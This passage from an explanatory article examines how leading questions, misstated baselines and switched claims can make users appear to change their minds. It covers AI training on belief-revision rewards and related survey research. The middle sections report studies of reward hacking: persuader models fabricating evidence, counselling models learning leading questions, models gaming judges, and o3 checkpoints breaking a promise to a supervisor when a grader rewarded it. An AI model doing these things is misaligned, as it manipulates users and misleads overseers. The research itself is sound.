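# Leading questions and reframing that make a person's beliefs appear to change

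## When is a change of mind only apparent?

An apparent change of mind is a difference between two records of a person's view that need not reflect any difference in what the person believes. A respondent may give a pollster different answers in March and June because the pollster reworded the question, or because the respondent was in a more agreeable mood the second time. Survey researchers have worried about this for decades, and the problem now arises in artificial intelligence too, because researchers have begun to train language models (the systems behind chatbots) on scores that rise when the other party to a conversation shifts position. A model can raise such a score by persuading someone, but it can also do so by asking a leading question (one whose wording or setting favours one answer), summarising the person's opening view as more extreme than it was, or steering the conversation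 to a slightly different claim and asking about that. The log may then record a change of mind even though the person's beliefs have stayed the same.

### Beliefs and statements of belief

A proposition is a claim in fixed words that can be true or false, or that a person can accept or reject. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the claim under debate in a persuasive dialogue, such as "Social media are making people stupid" or "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role."

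People seldom accept or reject such claims with complete certainty. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the usual scale, which runs from 0 for complete disbelief to 1 for complete certainty, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Claims about what a government ought to do fit this scale a little awkwardly, since some philosophers deny that they are true or false. Here the number can mean how firmly the person accepts the claim.

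Other people cannot see a person's credence, only their stated position, which is what the person says they think. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, started from the everyday observation that some people conform outwardly to their group's norms without really accepting them. A person's stated position can therefore change while their credence stays the same. A real update is a change in credence in the same proposition the person began with. An apparent update is a change in the recorded position, whether or not a real update caused it.

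A change of mind can be real without being justified. *BeliefShift* (2026), a proposed test of how AI systems handle users' changing opinions, distinguishes revision, where new evidence causes the new belief, from drift, where the user's opinion shifts only because the model keeps nudging. The two look much alike, and both are real changes because the person's credence moves in each. A user who drifted has a different grievance from one whose belief never moved but whose conversation went into the training data as a success.

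### A reward for revising beliefs

The case for rewarding changes of mind starts with the problem of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, which gives developers who train on user approval a reason to build assistants that agree with everyone. Anthropic, in the document that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, hopes instead that AI will help people to be "smarter and saner" and to see more truly "by their own lights". *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on how AI use may erode people's skills, proposes that developers reward critical thinking in its own right when they train assistants.

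A belief-revision reward is a training signal that rewards an AI system when the user seems to have revised a belief. The system tries out messages, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of message that scored well. It thereby learns a dialogue policy, which is its way of choosing the next message. The score may come from the user's own report or from a judge, either a person or a second language model, who reads the conversation and scores it. Often another language model, called a user simulator, plays the user.

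Researchers have already built rewards much like this one. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had one model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while another played a juror and reported a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a persuader for the shift in the other party's agreement with a target claim, rescaled so that gains count for more when agreement is already high. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives a reward after every turn, computed from the simulated listener's internal probabilities instead of its words.

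These systems push towards a position chosen in advance, whereas an assistant meant to encourage reflection would presumably be indifferent to where the user ends up. In both cases, the change in belief is the end position minus the start position, but this is easier to measure in the laboratory. Wei and colleagues set the juror's starting belief themselves, at 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one, and the claim at issue is conviction throughout. In an open-ended chat, somebody has to work out from the conversation both where the user began and which claim the user was talking about. If the assistant's own summaries supply that information, the assistant influences both of the positions used to calculate the change.

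That leaves room for reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts, without improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea as a gap between the true objective that developers care about and the proxy reward used in training. For a belief-revision reward, the proxy is the recorded shift. The true objective is harder to define, but it has to include at least a real change of mind.

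### Four parts of one score

Suppose the conversation starts with a proposition p and ends with a question about a proposition q, which may or may not be the same claim. Write c₀ for the user's credence before the conversation and c₁ for their credence after it. Let B be the baseline, the starting position that the assistant or the judge credits to the user, and let s₁(q) be the answer the user finally gives about q. The score is then

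A = s₁(q) − B

The user's answer may differ from their credence, so let s₁(q) = c₁(q) + e₁. The term e₁ is zero for a candid answer, negative when the user states less confidence than they have, and positive when they state more. With that in place, the score splits into four parts:

A = [c₁(p) − c₀(p)] + [c₁(q) − c₁(p)] + [c₀(p) − B] + e₁

The first bracket, c₁(p) − c₀(p), is the real change in the user's credence in the original claim, p. The second, c₁(q) − c₁(p), is the effect of changing the claim, measured as the difference between the user's current credence in q and in p. The third, c₀(p) − B, is the error in the baseline, which is the difference between the user's actual starting credence and the recorded one. The last term, e₁, is insincere expression. When the terms are added, c₁(p) and c₀(p) cancel, leaving c₁(q) + e₁ − B, which equals s₁(q) − B.

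This follows from arithmetic, whatever the numbers are. It holds whether the reward increases with movement in one direction only or with the size of A in either direction.

### An example: banning under-16s from social media

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from social media, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Suppose a user in another country wants their own government to do the same. Their credence in the proposition p, "social media should be banned for under-16s", is 0.80 both before and after the conversation.

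The user types that they think a ban is right because the apps are plainly harming children. The assistant replies, "So you're certain that a ban is the answer." The user came to talk about children and doesn't bother to correct the word "certain", so the log now records their confidence as 0.95. The assistant then brings up a fifteen-year-old who uses one of these apps to keep in touch with a parent abroad, and another whose only contact with people who share a rare illness is an online group. The user agrees that these are hard cases. They had thought about such cases before and had always assumed that a sensible law would make exceptions for them.

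The assistant asks, "Then would you really ban every under-16, with no exceptions?" This question is about q, which the user believes with probability 0.50 and would have given the same probability at the start if asked. But the assistant has been polite and obviously expects a no, so the user gives a lower number: "Put like that, I'm more against than for. Maybe 40%."

| Part of the score | Calculation | Amount |
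|---|---|---|
| Real change | c₁(p) − c₀(p) = 0.80 − 0.80 | 0 |
| Changed claim | c₁(q) − c₁(p) = 0.50 − 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Misstated baseline | c₀(p) − B = 0.80 − 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Insincere expression | e₁ = 0.40 − 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Score | A = 0.40 − 0.95 | −0.55 |

To a judge working from the log, the user seems to have gone from near certainty to mild opposition in a few minutes. But if asked the original question again, the user would still candidly answer 0.80.

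The largest part of the drop came from changing the claim, and this could happen with other users too. A ban with no exceptions is one kind of ban, so whenever q is right, p is too, and a consistent person can't have a higher credence in q than in p. The 0.30 difference is the user's credence that a ban is right but should have exceptions. An assistant that replaces a claim with a stricter version can therefore produce an apparent drop in credence in anyone who is consistent and thinks exceptions are at all likely to be right. Replacing a claim with a weaker version produces an apparent rise in the same way.

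### Reading the score

The record contains only the baseline and the final answer, not the user's credences, so a score of −0.55 fits many histories. It could come from the conversation above, in which the user did not change their mind, or from one in which the user really began at 0.95 on p, heard a good argument, and candidly ended at 0.40 on the same claim. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a reward compresses many different behaviours into one number, so a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

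The parts can also cancel out. Suppose a user's credence in p falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the user says so, but the log had recorded it as 0.60 from the start. The score is zero, so the training signal does not reflect the real update. A low score is therefore no better evidence that a person's mind is unchanged than a high score is that it has changed.

The changed-claim part can include a real change of mind about q. Suppose the hard cases lowered the user's credence in the no-exceptions ban (q) from 0.70 to 0.50, while their support for a ban in general (p) stayed at 0.80. They would have learned something, and it would be unfair to call the conversation a trick. But it would still be wrong to record a change of mind about p, and nobody could tell how far they had moved on q without knowing their initial credence in q. The analyst could instead measure real change on q, as c₁(q) − c₀(q),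 and attribute c₀(q) − c₀(p) to the switch of claim. The total is the same. Either way, the analyst needs the user's credence in the same claim before and after the conversation, and the log in the example has only their initial credence in p and their final credence in q.

People can understand the same words as different claims. Someone who has just spent ten minutes thinking about age checks may hear "banned" as "banned, with identity documents for everybody", and answer accordingly.

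These failures tend to occur together. Treating the user as certain made "no exceptions" sound like a fair follow-up, which then both changed the claim and signalled the hoped-for answer. Survey researchers have measured how much wording and question order alone can change answers. Separating these effects requires asking about p in the same words before and after, outside the conversation that earns the reward. Moore and colleagues asked people the same 0–100 question before, during and after a dialogue, which keeps the claim and the baseline fixed. They acknowledge that their measure is still self-reported belief, and that asking repeatedly can affect the answers.

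None of these failures requires an intention to deceive. An assistant can misread "I think" as "I am certain", testing a view against its strictest form is an ordinary way of thinking it through, and a user may agree out of politeness. A baseline can also be wrong when the assistant records it accurately. If a user claims to be "95% sure" but is privately at 0.80, later reporting 0.80 produces the same apparent change of −0.15.

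Wei and colleagues have some evidence on whether trained persuaders mislead intentionally, though it concerns invented facts, not baselines or switched claims. They collected claims that their prosecutor models had fabricated and asked the same models whether each was true, once outside the trial and once in the role of prosecutor. The models accepted some of their fabrications as true, more often when in role, and models from later stages of training were worse at recognising the same claims as false. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came partly from deception and partly from hallucination, in which a model fails to notice that a claim has no support.

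Moore and colleagues produced a large apparent shift using a fixed script, with no learned policy. Their "naive" persuader repeated one sentence each turn, declaring the proposition true or false. In one conversation, a language model played a user discussing whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, and the script moved the simulated belief from 0.03 to 0.92. In the matching conversation, GPT-5 argued its case and the belief stayed at 0.03.

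## Why would training reward these moves?

Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training on a score, works by comparison. In one common version, a language model writes several replies to the same conversation, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that reply's advantage. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 replies to each of 32 prompts at each of 200 steps, for a total of more than 100,000 replies.

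The algorithm has no information about why a reply scored well. When the score covers a whole conversation, it also has no information about which reply raised the score. In their multi-turn runs, Baldo and colleagues calculated one advantage per conversation and applied it to all of the model's replies in it. Suppose an assistant makes a fair point in one reply, overstates the user's opening view in the next and asks a leading question in a third, and the user then gives way. If the conversation scores well, all three replies become more likely, regardless of which one led the user to give way.

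When training rewards belief revision, the judge can assess only visible signs of it, such as "you're right", "I hadn't thought of that", or a lower rating than before. Training will tend to reinforce whichever methods produce those signs most often.

### Two routes to the same score

In an invented example, a judge awards the assistant 1 point if the user seems to have revised a belief and 0 otherwise. The assistant can argue honestly, or it can ask the user to agree to a weaker version of the claim. Someone who wants to ban under-16s from social media will probably agree that a ban "could have some drawbacks", and a hasty judge may count that as a revised belief.

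| Route | Recorded revisions | Real updates | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 20% | 20% | 6 |
| Weakened restatement | 60% | 0% | 2 |

Suppose the policy initially uses the restatement in 5% of conversations. Honest conversations score 0.20 on average and restatements score 0.60, so the overall average is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.22. This gives honest conversations an average advantage of −0.02 and restatements +0.38. Honest argument becomes less likely even though it changes one mind in five, because the algorithm compares its score with the higher overall average.

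Training spreads the habit slowly at first and then faster. If p is the share of conversations that use the restatement, the expected score is 0.20 + 0.40p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of p is 0.40 × p(1 − p). That slope is 0.019 when p is 5% and 0.10 when p is 50%, so training favors the restatement about five times as strongly once half of conversations use it. By the time all of them do, recorded revisions have risen from 22% to 60%, while real updates have fallen from 19% to zero.

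The number of turns, which this calculation ignores, makes the problem worse. Six turns leave room for one honest argument or three restatements. If each restatement had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 94% of conversations, though real users would probably grow wary. A tight limit on length can leave no room for an honest argument. The simulated trials that Wei and colleagues used for training, for example, lasted three rounds.

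Training favors these moves even more on hard topics. If honest argument worked only 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 honest conversations would contain no success at all. Every advantage in those groups would be zero, and the algorithm would learn nothing from them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* reports that when only the final outcome was rewarded, a growing share of groups had identical outcomes and contributed nothing to learning. If a trick occasionally succeeds in a group that would otherwise have none, the outcomes differ and the algorithm reinforces the trick.

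The argument depends on two conditions. The policy must sometimes produce the move, since p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero, and the judge must score the move higher than honest argument. If a stricter judge counted only 10% of restatements as revisions, then by the same arithmetic, training would eliminate them. Whether real policies and judges meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### What policies have learned

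The closest experiments, which use simulated listeners and a claim fixed in advance, show that rewarding belief shifts can encourage bad tactics. When Wei and colleagues rewarded prosecutors for shifting a stubborn juror's belief, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. We infer from such results and the selection argument that an assistant rewarded for real users' revisions would learn to misstate baselines or swap claims.

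The concern predates these experiments. Wei and colleagues cite two studies first released in 2024, one by Williams and colleagues and one by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that training on feedback can make models manipulative or dishonest. ΔBelief-RL is a more recent method with a confusingly similar name. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* describes its reward as the change in the probability that the agent itself gives to the right solution, so a user's concession earns nothing directly.

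The best evidence on questioning habits comes from Baldo and colleagues, although their reward was unrelated to changing beliefs. They trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a second model that predicts which of two replies clinical psychologists would prefer. They also tested the trained model on MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a judge model rates whole simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6. The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

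Another language model read samples of replies during a parallel run and described undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Its list of 20 for counselling includes asking two or more questions at once and making the patient pick from the counsellor's options. Another habit, close to a misleading restatement, is telling patients what they have realised before they have agreed to it, which is described in the list as something that "puts words in their mouth". After training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

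Stacked questions and either/or framing turned up again when Baldo and colleagues trained on longer conversations, with a simulated patient and up to four counsellor replies in each. The reward still rose while MindEval scores fell, even though the longer conversations gave the reward model evidence of the counsellor repeating itself. The description of the either/or framing in this run is close to a definition of a leading question: it "steers the member toward the assistant's pre-selected interpretations" ("member" means the patient).

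Dynalize, the proposed remedy, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, the model that looks for bad habits reads 32 recent replies along with their scores, and it can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and each match lowers the reply's score by half a point. A penalty lapses when none of the replies sampled at a step triggers it. The final MindEval score was 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without it, and two other judge models also rated the Dynalize result higher. The average reply with Dynalize showed fewer than two of the habits.

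Retraining the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the known exploits to the original set of about 30,000, but MindEval scores still rose and then fell. Most of the habits found this time were new, such as offering an interpretation of the patient's experience before asking about it, but stacked questions appeared again. Dynalize is also limited, because it can penalise a habit only after the policy has begun to show it.

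So training can spread leading questions through most of a model's replies without anyone intending it. The study did not measure whether those questions changed what patients said. Baldo and colleagues also point out that a stacked question need not be harmful on its own, but becomes a problem when the same pattern appears everywhere.

### Judges with the answer in front of them

A judge of belief revision has to infer what happened in a person's mind. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. Their judge had a much easier task because it could see what the person actually said next, but the model still learned to exploit the judge. The judge scored each prediction for similar meaning and completeness, up to 2 points in total.

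Among models that reasoned before replying, the score rose to about 1.8, but the average log-probability they gave to the real human replies fell from −3.56 to −10.2 (closer to zero is better). In blind comparisons with real replies, the original model had won 36.5% of the time, and the judge-trained models never won. They had learned to write at great length, reaffirm details of the conversation for no reason, ask needless clarifying questions, repeat recent lines word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets.

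Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. A stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to fool with the same tricks. But they never trained against that judge, so the experiment cannot show which tricks would have worked on it.

Besides a set of habits, a policy might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They took four saved checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader who preferred one thing and company leaders,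 or users, who preferred the opposite. Another copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy does what its supposed grader prefers, the model is seeking reward.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also shifted their coding style further towards what the grader supposedly preferred, although the evidence was mixed on some of them.

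If a policy like this could detect that its score depended on users appearing to change their minds, it could search for ways to produce that appearance and might not need to discover the weakened restatement by accident. But Højmark and colleagues tested models on coding tasks and a few dilemmas about honesty, not on conversations about a user's beliefs, and they say that a model may seek reward in one setting and not another.

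### Are simulated users too easy to convince?

Most developers couldn't find people for 100,000 practice conversations, so they usually train with user simulators instead. This adds the risk that the policy will learn moves that work on a simulator but that a person would resist, and the training scores won't show the problem.

A fair amount of evidence indicates that user simulators are too agreeable. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions of politeness in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that simulators create an "easy mode" for the systems they test. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that simulated customers also stay interested in cases where real customers lose interest.

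Moore and colleagues' results with a "naive" persuader are more relevant, since politeness isn't concession. The persuader shifted an ordinary simulated target by +0.076 on average, which they call excessive, compared with −0.069 for a target that explicitly tracked its beliefs.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's stated position, and had five simulators write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 after 50% in a smaller sample. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than real users did.

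However, the simulators' pushback had different causes. Luna disputed 21% of the challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those it considered incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. Luna also pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with the user, sometimes correcting the position it was supposed to hold. Huang compares Luna to an expert checking facts rather than a user holding a position. Language models did the labelling, and the percentages exclude people who left without replying, but the contrast is large.

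Results from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where posters mark the replies that changed their view, are also mixed. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models to play the poster and judge 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Four models accepted arguments too readily, three resisted too much, and one erred about equally in both directions. Even the best model agreed poorly with the posters' own judgments, scoring 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

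Simulators don't always concede more readily than people, so what matters for training is which moves they concede to. A weakened version of a claim is usually easier to defend than the original, so a simulator that mostly checks facts is unlikely to dispute it, whereas a person might object, "That isn't what I said." If this conjecture is right, a simulator could push back more than people do overall and still accept weakened restatements too easily.

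Making the simulator more stubborn may not fix the problem either. Wei and colleagues found fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a stubborn one.

A persuader's tactics can also fit one simulated listener too closely. In *ToMAP*, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small persuader's effect on the model it had trained against from 12.75 to 17.42 points on one set of topics, but lowered its effect on another model, Phi-4, from 19.44 to 16.28. Training on more varied listeners may help. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared training on one idealised kind of listener with training on a mixture, then tested the persuaders on a more realistic range of simulated listeners. The mixture helped two of the three persuaders, raising one's average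 belief change from 0.257 to 0.440, and slightly hurt the third. When the reward is for belief revision, this robustness is welcome only if the policy has learned to argue well, because a misleading question that works on many kinds of simulated listener may be more likely to work on people too.

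## How far can the order and wording of questions change an answer?

In an episode of the 1980s British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby explains how a pollster can find the public both for and against bringing back national service, Britain's old system of compulsory military service, by first asking a few leading questions. The polling company Ipsos tested this in February 2024. Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* reports that 2,158 adults in Great Britain took part online. Half were asked one of Sir Humphrey's two series of questions, and half were asked the other. Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, gives the results question by question.

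| Series A | Yes | Series B | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about young people without jobs? | 52% | Worried about the danger of war? | 63% |
| Worried about rising teenage crime? | 81% | Worried about the growth of armaments? | 73% |
| A lack of discipline in comprehensive schools? | 72% | A danger in giving young people guns and teaching them how to kill? | 79% |
| Would young people welcome some authority and leadership? | 59% | Wrong to force people to take up arms against their will? | 79% |
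| Would you favour bringing back national service? | 45% (no: 38%) | Would you oppose bringing it back? | 48% (no: 34%) |

After series A, 45% supported national service and 38% opposed it. After series B, 34% supported it and 48% opposed it, if a "no" to the last question counts as support. Support went from 7 points ahead of opposition to 14 points behind.

The whole difference cannot be attributed to the first four questions, because the fifth also changed, from "favour" to "oppose". Some people tend to say yes whatever the question, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Here it would have added to support in series A and to opposition in series B, the same direction as the effects of order and wording. To separate these effects, Ipsos would have needed four groups, one for each combination of series and final question. It would also have needed a group that answered only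 the final question, to find out whether series A raised support or series B lowered it. Ipsos ran the poll as a warning, not to separate these effects, and says that it would never ask about such a topic in this way.

Question order alone can change the share of people who give an answer by about ten percentage points. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes an experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on a compulsory year of military or civilian service. Interviewers asked the same question about young men either before or after one about young women. When the question about men came first, 43.4% of people strongly favoured the idea for men, compared with 33.1% when it came second.

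These polls compare different people, whereas a belief-revision reward compares two positions held by one person. Someone who has already told an assistant what they think may want to stick to it, so the polls may overstate what leading questions could do in a conversation. But an assistant can fit its questions to the person, which a questionnaire can't. There is some evidence that one person will give both answers. Greenberg, Huff and colleagues (2021), in *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions*, studied a survey that asked a question about refusing service to gay and lesbian people on religious grounds, then repeated it in a different place. Some respondents answered differently the second time, and support for refusing service was lower when the question appeared alongside questions about refusing service to other groups.

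### What earlier questions do

An earlier question can bring a consideration to mind. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in December 2008, 88% of Americans who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not just rated him. The first group had learned nothing new about Bush, but he was presumably on their minds.

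The effect of an earlier question sometimes depends on how the person answered it, and not just on the topic it raised. Smith examined a survey that asked people how much confidence they had in major companies, either before or after a set of gloomy statements such as "The rich get richer and the poor get poorer." Among people who agreed with that statement, 22.6% had a great deal of confidence when asked before the statements, and 11.9% when asked after. Among people who disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 38.9%. Both groups had read the same statements, so the effect depended on how people had responded to them. Four of the six cases Smith examined showed this pattern. An assistant might therefore make a particular answer more likely by first getting the person to agree with statements that are easy to accept.

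Earlier answers can also constrain later ones, because people like to be consistent. In the most famous example, from 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home. Among people who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% were willing to admit the Communist ones. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute the difference to a norm of evenhandedness, since people who had demanded access for their own side found it hard to refuse the other. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%, according to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014). The gap had nearly halved, almost entirely because more people would now admit Communist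 reporters without first being asked about American ones.

Stark and colleagues tested the same norm with a pair of questions from 1947 about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to give money to political campaigns. In the original experiment, asking a question second rather than first lowered support for union contributions from 23% to 16% and raised support for business contributions from 14% to 24%. If the norm explains this effect, it should appear only where people favour one group over the other. Surveys from 2013 to 2015 mostly fit that prediction. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where unions were still the more popular donors, support for business contributions rose by roughly four to six points when that question came second. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, support for union contributions rose instead,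 by about five points. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people rated the two much alike, the order made no significant difference.

Survey researchers call it assimilation when two answers move closer together because of the order of the questions, and contrast when they move apart. Several causes could produce either pattern. Gallup found assimilation in September 1997 when it asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) reports that 50% said yes about Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between them was 18 points when each man came first and 3 points when each came second. The same kind of question about two Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, produced contrast. According to *Are Quantum Models for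 Order Effects Quantum?* (2017), one man's rating fell by 8 points when he came second and the other's rose by 4.

An earlier question can also change what people take a later one to mean, which matters more for belief-revision rewards. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Only 48.1% agreed if they had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Schuman and Presser suggested that people subtract the case they have just considered, and so take the next question to be about every reason except birth defects. If so, the two groups answered different questions, and the drop belongs under "changed claim" in the four-part score.

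But Smith found a drop of about 13 points both among people who accept birth defects as a reason for abortion and among those who don't. The subtraction account predicts a drop only in the first group, since the second has nothing to subtract. Smith offers two other explanations. Wanting no more children may look like a weak reason next to a strong one, or the earlier question may lead people to assume that the later one excludes special circumstances of any kind. Stark and colleagues found the effect again in most countries, at about 10 points in the United States and over 20 in Germany, but also in places where neither subtraction nor contrast predicted it. Researchers have reproduced this large effect for decades without agreeing on whether question order changes people's opinions or their understanding of the question.

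Finally, a question can give the person new information. Smith gives the example of asking "Did you know that 50,000 Americans die each year because of drunk drivers?" before a question about tougher penalties. If the figure is true and the person didn't know it, a change in their answer could reflect a real and justified change in belief, though Smith calls this a propaganda effect.

### What the wording does

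Loaded terms are the simplest case. In 2005, 51% of Americans told Pew they favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". The polling firm YouGov found a similar difference in Britain. When it asked about removing "migrants" who arrive "illegally on small boats", 53% were in favour, compared with 48% when it asked about "refugees" arriving "by sea".

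A presupposition is an assumption built into a question, so that any direct answer seems to accept it. YouGov gives the deliberately crude example of asking how far people believe that "this current corrupt Conservative government" is doing a bad job. Someone who answers "not at all" has defended the government's performance without disputing that it is corrupt. A subtler case is the Series B question about giving young people guns. It doesn't mention national service, but anyone who reaches the final question will probably connect the two, even though a national service scheme need not involve guns.

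The largest differences in YouGov's experiments came from giving a reason for only one side. YouGov randomly split respondents into three groups and asked each group one question about the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty behind much of Britain's human rights law.

| Question | For leaving | For staying | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to control who enters the country | 38% | 41% | 21% |
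| Agree or disagree: stay, to protect everyone's rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Neutral: withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |

The lead for staying was 3 points when the question gave a reason for leaving and 40 points when it gave a reason for staying, a difference of 37. The last column, which is the remainder after the other two, suggests that people switching sides doesn't explain all of this. Compared with the neutral question, the reason for staying added 13 points to "stay" but left support for withdrawal almost unchanged, so it seems to have drawn mainly on people who would otherwise have given no opinion. The reason for leaving added 18 points to "leave", of which at most 11 could have come from that group. YouGov chose the topic because few people have strong views on it, so the effect of one-sided wording is probably near its largest here. The slanted questions also used an agree/disagree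 format and the neutral one didn't, so some of the difference may be due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Sometimes the added words change the proposition. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% favoured it "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". A person could consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second, since only the second includes the risk of heavy casualties.

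Strict framing effects are different because the facts stay the same and only the description changes. A doctor can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation (a gain frame) or that 10% die (a loss frame), and a consistent patient should react the same way to both. Greenberg and Harris (2022), in *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact*, tested something close to this in a survey of mostly conservative Americans on military spending. They gave some people the current figure as a share of all government spending and others the same sum as a share of discretionary spending, the part the government isn't already committed to, which makes the figure look much larger. In the first group, 62% said the country was spending too little, compared with 26.5% in the second. The two frames aren't strictly equivalent, because each percentage also carries information about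 the rest of the budget. Still, the sum was the same and both statements were true, so an assistant could use either one and pass a fact-check.

Acquiescence on its own seems to have a weaker effect. When YouGov asked whether people agreed that the British government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% did. Adding "or disagree" to the question made no real difference (24%). When YouGov asked instead whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the drop of five to seven points to acquiescence. That may overstate its effect, since the last version also offered a comfortable middle answer, which can have a large effect by itself. In Greenberg and Harris's survey, offering "about right" cut the share saying "too little" from 61% to 30%. The tendency to agree is nonetheless well established. *Replication of Two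 GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that an effect of the agree/disagree format found in 1974 generally appeared again in 1982. Pew adds that acquiescence is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as an interviewer, though politeness towards it could have the same result.

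People can also agree with only part of a question. In a study for the British broadcaster Channel 4, 52% of people aged 13 to 27 agreed that the UK would be better off with a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections", and newspapers reported that Generation Z wanted a dictator. Duffy and Morini (2025) tested different wordings on about 2,000 people of the same age in *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?*, a report from King's College London. Agreement was 39% with Channel 4's wording, 28% with the same words but the part about parliament and elections in bold capitals, and 22% when "a dictator" replaced "a strong leader".

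The capitals are the most instructive part of this experiment because they changed only what people noticed. They reduced agreement mainly by making more people neutral. The share answering "neither agree nor disagree" rose from 23% to 32%, while the share who disagreed rose only from 31% to 34%. Duffy and Morini think that many respondents had liked the sound of "strong leader" and skimmed the rest. The answers to their follow-up questions support this. Of those who agreed with Channel 4's version, 61% then said that members of parliament (MPs) should be able to check the leader's actions. In the group that saw the word "dictator", only 6% agreed with the statement and also wanted no control by MPs and no national elections.

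The share of young people in Britain who appear to want a dictator ranges from 6% to 52%, depending on how the question is asked. Duffy and Morini clearly prefer the lower end, and they are probably right, but they admit that the follow-up questions may have made people feel challenged. A question can also be leading if it makes someone spell out an unattractive implication of their view.

### Is there a settled opinion to measure?

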